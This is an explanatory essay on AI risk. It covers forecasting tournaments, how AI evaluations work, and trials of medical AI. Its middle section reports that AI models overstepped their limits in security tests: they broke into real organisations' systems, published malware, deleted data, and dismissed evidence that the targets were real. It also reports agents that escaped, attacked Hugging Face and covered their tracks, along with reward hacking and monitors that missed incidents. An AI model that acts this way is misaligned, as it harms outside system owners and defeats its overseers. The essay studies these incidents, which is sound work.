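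In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and more effort. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Risk Analysis* published the results in December 2025, when the opinions they recorded were more than two years old. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the 11 "concerned" participants, all of whom were specialists. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

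At the start of the discussion, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many of those who had changed their estimates did not credit the discussion. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI takes control but people and the economy survive, so the figures may understate how worried the concerned group was.

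Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't seem to explain the gap, because both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Their disagreement was about what would happen next:

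- how long AI would take to move far beyond human abilities
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics, though less worried about this century, saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over that period, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

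Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, most of which would be answered by 2030. Good cruxes are hard to find. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks a test of AI is equally likely to go well or badly. If a bad result would raise their estimate to 25%, a good result has to lower it to 15%, or 20% would be the wrong estimate today. A question can therefore bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree about the likely answer or would draw different conclusions from it. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

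One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an independent group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said such a demonstration would affect them more than theoretical arguments did, and the concerned group said they would worry less if years passed without one. Otherwise the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that try to gain power. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, did little to change either group's forecasts.

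The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that people who predict a break with history need a longer argument than people who expect more of the same. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to convince forecasters with good records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

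That reply is probably unrealistic about how much eight weeks can change people's minds, since scholars rarely abandon a theory after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had tried it in other fields, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. But the small change in views over those eight weeks is still evidence against the hope that AI's critics and enthusiasts would agree if they talked more.

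### Where opposing arguments part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied disagreements in long podcast interviews, without bringing anyone together. They took almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026 and broke the guests' arguments about AI's risks into premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions or values. They then compared optimists and pessimists on the same subject and looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the speakers.

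Computer scientist Yann LeCun told podcaster Lex Fridman that fears of AI catastrophe are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, said that nobody could guarantee permanent control over superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether past success in countering new technologies is relevant if humanity gets no second chance.

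Across the whole debate on extinction, beliefs about causes made up 40% of root disagreements, forecasts 26% and values only 11%. In the debate on jobs, forecasts made up 48%, beliefs about causes 38% and values 7%. Guests mostly agreed that AI would eliminate some jobs but disagreed about whether new jobs would replace them, as happened after earlier inventions.

In the debate on AI companions, causes were still the largest source of disagreement, but about a third of the disagreements were about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her evidence but thought real human contact was better, so more data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement. Because the debate was small, the unusually large share of disagreements about values could be due to chance.

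An earlier version of the paper, also called *Why They Disagree*, sorted premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. The September 2026 version treats forecasts as a separate type, which greatly changes the picture of the jobs debate.

Language models did nearly all of this sorting. DeepSeek and Claude analysed the material separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision. In the extinction debate, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74% of the time and placed it in exactly the same premises 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time.

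Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, not with the original interviews, and Koçak and colleagues report no similar check on the later steps, in which the models classified the disagreements by type. The models also supplied premises that speakers had left unstated, including 42.5% of the premises about values. The gap between 66% for causes and forecasts and 11% for values is too large for a few wrong labels to explain, but the real gap could be smaller if the models were consistently biased in how they recognised values.

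A more serious limit is that Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagree about one risk, not people who disagree about which risk should come first. The economist Paul Krugman said that automation was no greater a threat than before, while the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that talk of superintelligence distracts from problems such as job losses. The models could not find a premise on which the two disagreed. Ng's point was about which problem deserves attention. The study therefore supports the view that disputes about extinction are mainly about how the world works, but it provides little evidence on the distraction argument or the special claims of people who are already badly off. Fridman's guests are also not a cross-section of the people who study or suffer from AI's harms.

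### What forecasts of unprecedented events can show

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% forecasts by counting whether it rained on about ten out of a hundred such days, but extinction forecasts can't be checked this way. Even waiting until 2100 would help little. The sceptics in the 2023 project gave a 99.88% chance that no catastrophe would happen by then, and the concerned group gave 80%. If none happened, someone who had started out equally confident in both groups would favour the sceptics by only 56 to 44.

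Short-range predictions are easier to check, and 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

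The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and bioweapons. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about humanity's long-term future than people who did badly, so the results don't establish that superforecasters are also too relaxed about catastrophe. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, and there is no trend to extend for an event that has never happened.

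One response is to stop asking for a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a six-sided die with a star visible on one side and three other sides that may or may not have one. The known star supports a "belief" of 1/6 that a star will come up, but as many as four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. A forecaster could report both numbers for an AI catastrophe, and a wide gap between them would show that much is unknown. Policymakers might find two numbers less convenient than one, but seeing both would keep them from treating a guess as a measured probability.

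Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, defends explicit numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Much like AI Impacts, he argues that politicians already rely on estimates they seldom state. The two groups' forecasts "might both be wrong", but stating them lets other people challenge them. Forecasts can show that an expert fears a deadly accident far more than extinction, or that the risk seems to depend on how fast AI improves, but they do not settle whether a government should put a 21% risk ahead of an 18% one.

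## How computer scientists test AI models for risk

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would influence them more than theoretical arguments would. Computer scientists test for such abilities by giving models tasks and recording what the models do. In some of these tests in 2026, models that were supposed to attack practice targets broke into real organisations' systems instead.

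### How an evaluation works

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could break into computer networks. Its testers would work through roughly five steps:

1. They define the danger precisely enough to test it. "Good at hacking" is too vague, so they might ask whether the model can get into a small company's network without human help.
2. They build a task. In cybersecurity this is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a practice machine and tell the model to retrieve it.
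3. They run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. They do this many times because the model won't behave identically in every run.
4. They score the runs. Anyone can check whether the model found the flag, but for behaviour such as deception, testers often have another language model grade the transcripts and then read a sample themselves.
5. They infer what the model might do outside the test.

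Statistics help only a little in predicting a model's behaviour in use from its test results. If a model behaves well in all of n test runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. After 150 clean runs, that is 2%, or 20,000 bad outcomes in a million uses. This limit holds only if those uses resemble the test runs.

Computer scientists test both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and the two require different methods. Capability testers want the model's best performance, so they remove its safeguards, give it tools and let it try repeatedly. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt. In behaviour tests, also called propensity tests, testers observe what a model does when it could act well or badly, so coaching it towards either would spoil the result.

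A simulation by Anthropic shows the difference between a model's skill at attacking and its willingness to attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), about 700 AI agents then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack and made the break-in easy, so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked. Researchers had also deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting a task's flaws to score well instead of doing the work. This variant attacked in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 presumably had similar skills, so the variant attacked because of what its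 training had taught it to do.

As models become more capable, developers can rely less on the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm. They have to argue instead that it will behave well, which is harder to show because nobody can test every situation.

### Test models that entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered outsiders' systems without permission. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

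| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | They were part of a simulation | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Tried to enter several unrelated systems and got into one | They were part of a replica of the internet | It recognised that a target was real and stopped |
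| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, copied user data and deleted records | The company was real but belonged to the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside machine and read one person's data | They belonged to the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. The company then regarded them as closer to operational failures, mainly because two of the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September it considered that view too generous and attributed the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

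The case for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions during the incident. The researchers also replayed a key decision with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet.

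Opus 4.7 responded to rules, but not to proof that the company was real, which it had already accepted. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays, but in 23% when a notice said that access was not permitted, and in none when the operator prohibited it. Clear rules might therefore have prevented that incident. They would have been less reliable with Mythos 5, which stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder of the rules was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

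Anthropic also identified one of its own decisions as a possible cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task had no legitimate solution. It released the version without the exercises because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse. Safety researchers and structural critics can both rightly cite this case, the former as a dangerous tendency in a model and the latter as a company that preferred a more convenient product.

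### How speculative the risk still is

The claim that AI models will take harmful actions on real systems without anyone asking them to is no longer speculative, although critics of AI safety have often used that word for the broader risk of losing control over AI. The examples come from more than one company. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

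The claim that AI could escape control permanently and kill people on a vast scale depends on several further steps, for which the incidents provide much less evidence. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command to stop didn't work. OpenAI's incident is closer to what safety researchers fear, because the agents coordinated and tried to hide what they had done. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

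The incidents also showed weaknesses in the tests. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that could not be solved within the rules. A monitor built on another Claude model would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

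### Construct validity and artificial settings

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by breaking the rules. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time. By contrast, the three incidents disclosed in July came from six runs out of about 141,000, or roughly 1 in 23,500.

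Neither number measures how often models cause harm in ordinary use. In the simulation, an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The 141,000 runs came from cybersecurity exercises, many of which presumably gave the model no reason to leave the practice network. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often people give its models the kind of impossible or ambiguous task that triggers this behaviour.

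The simulation also has a construct validity problem. In every run in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had written, correctly, that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. The test may therefore have measured willingness to break the rules of a game rather than willingness to cause harm, and many people who rob banks in video games would never rob a real one. But Mythos 5 gave the same excuse while it was attacking real systems. If a model can't reliably tell a simulation from reality, or decides that a situation is fake because that is convenient, then its conduct in simulations matters. The test should be taken seriously for this reason, but the 82% figure doesn't measure behavior outside the simulation.

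Artificial settings can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that future models may recognise tests and behave better in them, so its results could overstate or understate the risk.

Capability tests have similar weaknesses. METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt some real software tasks, and its code often passed all the automated checks but very rarely passed a manual review. Most benchmarks, as Understanding AI points out, use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which made it hard to measure how much better it was than earlier models.

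Social scientists have long checked whether a number measures what they want it to measure. Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, gives the example of health systems that use the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs. The estimate goes wrong because a patient's insurance affects what hospitals bill. Other researchers have urged AI developers to borrow social scientists' methods for catching such errors. Mussgnug agrees that this would help but warns that in education, developers often adopted only the parts they could turn into statistical tests and left out harder questions, such as what counts as learning. He points out that if AI for schools or hospitals counted as part of education or medicine, its makers would already have to meet those fields' standards. In medicine, that would include checking whether a model that scores well on a benchmark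 also performs well with patients.

Evaluators can reply that an imperfect test is still useful for comparisons. Anthropic puts most trust in results that compare two conditions, because a grader that is too strict in one will usually be too strict in the other. Crash tests are useful in a similar way. Few drivers hit a concrete block at exactly the test speed, but safety engineers have compared test scores with injuries in real accidents and found that cars that do better in the laboratory tend to protect people better on the road. AI testers have hardly any real accidents to compare with their results, which is one reason the 2026 incidents are so valuable to them.

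### Developers' control over the evidence

Outsiders can test a released model, but they need the developer's permission to examine unreleased models, training methods and internal results. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR had more independence in the earlier *Frontier Risk Report*. According to METR, the four companies decided which of their non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control.

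Control over publication mattered more in November, when METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has developed safeguards against them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

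Readers can check only part of the evidence, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In the published benchmark analysis, METR estimates that recent progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The public evidence is therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling, and readers who want a narrower estimate have to trust METR's judgment.

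There are reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it listed the kinds of evidence that it could not describe. It has also criticised the company before, concluding in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). On the other hand, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it complains about redactions. Aviation inspectors don't depend on an airline's permission to return, and government testing bodies could in principle have the same security.

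Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that giving evaluators deep access is a way to be accountable without publishing information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. People who fear a race between AI companies have reason to take this argument seriously, because publishing a method for faster progress would help every competitor. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's profits, and the public can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or profit.

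Access allowed METR, an outside evaluator, to correct the public record, which would otherwise have contained only Anthropic's more reassuring version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report the company gave a central estimate just below two and said that a higher figure was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

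### Why the same results divide computer scientists

People can accept all these findings and still disagree about what will happen next. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might lead a swarm of AI agents to attack hospitals next time. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the same article that media hype about existential risk was out of proportion to the likelihood of that risk.

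The best-known disagreement is between the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN at the end of 2025 that he was probably more worried than two years earlier, because AI had improved at reasoning and deceiving people faster than he expected. Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Both fear that systems far more capable than people will pursue goals that conflict with ours and resist attempts to stop them.

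The evidence from 2026 supports part of their case. Models used other people's property to reach a goal, although nobody had told them to attack outsiders. AI is also improving quickly, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures even before METR's assessment. But in Anthropic's incidents, the models were always pursuing the goal that the testers had set. More capable models also don't always behave worse. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5, though more often than the older Opus 4.6 (33% against 21%).

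Yann LeCun, the third winner, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops AI with a model of the physical world. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. One of his older arguments is that they produce text one piece at a time, so errors build up. If each step has an independent chance e of a fatal error, the chance of completing n steps is

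(1 − e)ⁿ

The formula gives a model with a 1% chance of error at each step less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps, because it treats every mistake as fatal. But current models can recover from many of their mistakes. The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions, during which the model tried one route after another until it had published its software. METR's and Epoch AI's figures also show no sign of the slowdown one might expect if language models were a dead end. LeCun could still be right that language models lack a sound understanding of the world, and he could cite a model that spent most of its run claiming that the internet was fake, but a model can do damage without human-level understanding.

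Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, disagree with Hinton and Bengio mainly about what happens after a model leaves the laboratory. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than with a separate species that has its own plans. It distinguishes between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online law journal, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Diffusion is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work.

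They have since become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Even then, he doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative but still expect human institutions to set the pace. They want many defences against its risks, above all resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks and recover.

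Faster progress in the laboratory does not refute this view, because a company can double its rate of invention while hospitals and law firms adopt AI as slowly as before. The incidents challenge it more, because slow adoption offers little protection against an agent that acts through computers already connected to the internet. The repository that hosted Mythos 5's software removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it, and none of their owners had decided to adopt Claude. Yet Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it, so ordinary defences mostly worked, although one of the systems leaked its credentials.

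So each side can read the same incident as support for its own view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. Evidence about self-improvement might still change minds on both sides, since Narayanan has named it as an exception to his argument. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". Better evidence would show what is holding AI back and how soon that might change. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw details of bottlenecks and forecasts at Anthropic but could not publish them.

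## How medical researchers test AI for harm

Medical researchers want to know what happens to patients when an AI model is used, but a test of the model records only what the model does. They have learned from drug trials that a treatment can look excellent in early tests and then help nobody. They therefore rank evidence by how directly it measures patients' health, and they have begun to rank evidence about AI the same way.

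### From old records to patients' lives

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that looks for cancer in breast X-rays. The developers will usually have done a retrospective test, running the model on old X-rays from women whose diagnoses they already know. In a prospective study, researchers run it on new patients as they arrive, which shows whether it works with current scanners and patients. In a randomized trial, they assign women by chance to screening with or without the model, so that a later difference between the groups is probably due to the model rather than the women's age or wealth. The hospital then has to keep monitoring the model, because patients, equipment and treatments change.

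Most healthcare AI products never get far in testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fewer than 2% of healthcare AI models other than language models get past the prototype stage, and that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used data from real patients.

Breast screening is an exception. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do.

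Finding more cancers would be a good benchmark result, but it doesn't show that any woman is better off. Some of the extra cancers might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated for nothing. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and may have been missed at the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI group was not meaningfully worse off. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so nobody knows whether AI support prevents any.

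In one trial of colonoscopy, AI that highlights suspicious growths raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in small adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a letter in a medical journal, calls for large studies to find out whether better detection leads to fewer cases of bowel cancer and fewer deaths.

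This caution comes partly from trials in the late 1980s of drugs meant to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs did suppress them, but patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than patients who took a placebo.

Exam scores are even less direct evidence of how a model affects patients' health. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84–90% on those that resemble the US medical licensing exam, but 45–69% on those that imitate clinical work. The two kinds use different questions and scoring, so the gap does not measure how much ability a model loses in a clinic. But a hospital could get a very different impression of a model depending on which score the vendor quoted.

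Monitoring matters because a model can fail for a long time before anybody notices. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily see a pattern of errors. Many hospitals still don't look for one. Of 2,425 American hospitals that used predictive models, 61% checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias, according to a study that Bielick and colleagues cite. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to check than well-funded ones.

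### A trial of chatbots with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports the first large trial of general-purpose chatbots as medical advisers for the public. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

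Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

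| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Roughly 47% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies the figure of roughly 47%. People did worse with a chatbot than with their usual sources, although the chatbot on its own did far better than either group. In April 2026 the journal published *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which fixes mislabelled axes in one figure and doesn't change the results.

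The conversations show some of what went wrong. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking them out.

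The participants were not ill, and this could have affected the results in either direction. A person with real chest pain can answer a question that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts more when lying down. But that person may also be frightened and describe the symptoms less clearly than a paid volunteer would.

### Where the 61 points went

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, while people using them did so in about 34%. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), researchers in computer science and related fields divided this 61-percentage-point gap into three steps. At each step they replaced one convenient feature of the benchmark with something closer to real use.

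| Who writes and who decides | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete description, and the model's answer is final | 95% | |
| Members of the public describe the symptoms in one message | 83% | 12 |
| They talk to the chatbot over several turns | 64% | 19 |
| They decide what to make of its advice | 34% | 30 |

The second loss is surprising because a chatbot can ask about missing symptoms during a conversation. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 16 participants began with an incomplete description, and only seven of them added symptoms later. The chatbots may not have asked enough questions.

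According to Raman and colleagues, developers can study the first two losses, from patients' wording and long conversations, by collecting transcripts and building them into a better benchmark. They need experiments with people to study the third, because transcripts alone don't show what people will do with advice. By this account, even an excellent benchmark would explain only about half of the gap.

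The size of each loss depends on the order of the steps. If researchers had introduced conversation first and let doctors write all the messages, the score might have fallen by only 5 points, to 90%, because doctors know which details matter. When members of the public then took over the writing, the score would have fallen by another 26 points, to the same 64%. (The 5 and the 26 are invented.) Researchers would then have attributed most of the loss to wording instead of conversation, although the chatbots and the people were the same. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the breakdown as a rough guide to what developers should test first.

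They add that the first two steps total 31 points whichever comes first. This holds only if people's use of the advice comes last. If researchers had started with that step, and shown participants the chatbots' answers to the doctors' complete descriptions, people might have followed those clearer answers more often, and the loss from human decisions might have been much smaller than 30 points. The middle figure is also uncertain. By Bean and colleagues' own count, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Using that count would move a few points from the second loss to the third.

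The third loss is still hard to dismiss. If the chatbots named a relevant condition in 64% of conversations but only 34% of final answers included one, then at most 53% of the people who saw a relevant condition named one in their final answer.

The trial's larger drop, from 95% to 34%, was in naming the illness. Choosing the right service usually matters more for a patient's safety, and accuracy there fell from 56% for the models alone to about 44% for people using them. The models alone chose the wrong service almost half the time, so better communication with users would not have been enough to make their advice safe.

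These percentages don't describe the chatbots people use now, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. With newer models, users may get better questions and a clearer indication of which possibility is urgent, which could shrink all three losses. But newer models may also score 99% on their own and still leave users no better off. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will help real users, and only another trial with current models could settle that.

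### When the user is a health worker

There is little sign so far that medical training helps people use AI well, even though clinicians know which symptoms to report and can recognise bad advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

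Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested AI advice with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each of 660 visits, a community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan. These workers have three years' training and often stand in for doctors. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and rated both versions without being told which was which. An error in the records system broke the blinding in the first weeks, so the ratings cover only later visits. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

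The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the model's advice, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. Three academic physicians, who saw only the paperwork for 59 selected patients, also preferred the revised plans and found errors in noticeably fewer of them.

The physicians who had met the patients found something wrong with 64% of the original plans. The model's advice lowered that share by about one percentage point, which could be chance. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer necessary medicines but contained more useless tests. Laboratory results showed that the advice led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of patients they found with any of the three conditions.

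The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training and gave the model more credit for its advice on high blood pressure, which can take years to cause obvious harm. But a reviewer who reads only the notes can't tell what the health worker failed to notice or write down. A model that makes notes tidier could therefore get better reviews without helping patients. Many other studies of medical AI also rely on reviewers who see only notes, so the disagreement raises doubts about their results too.

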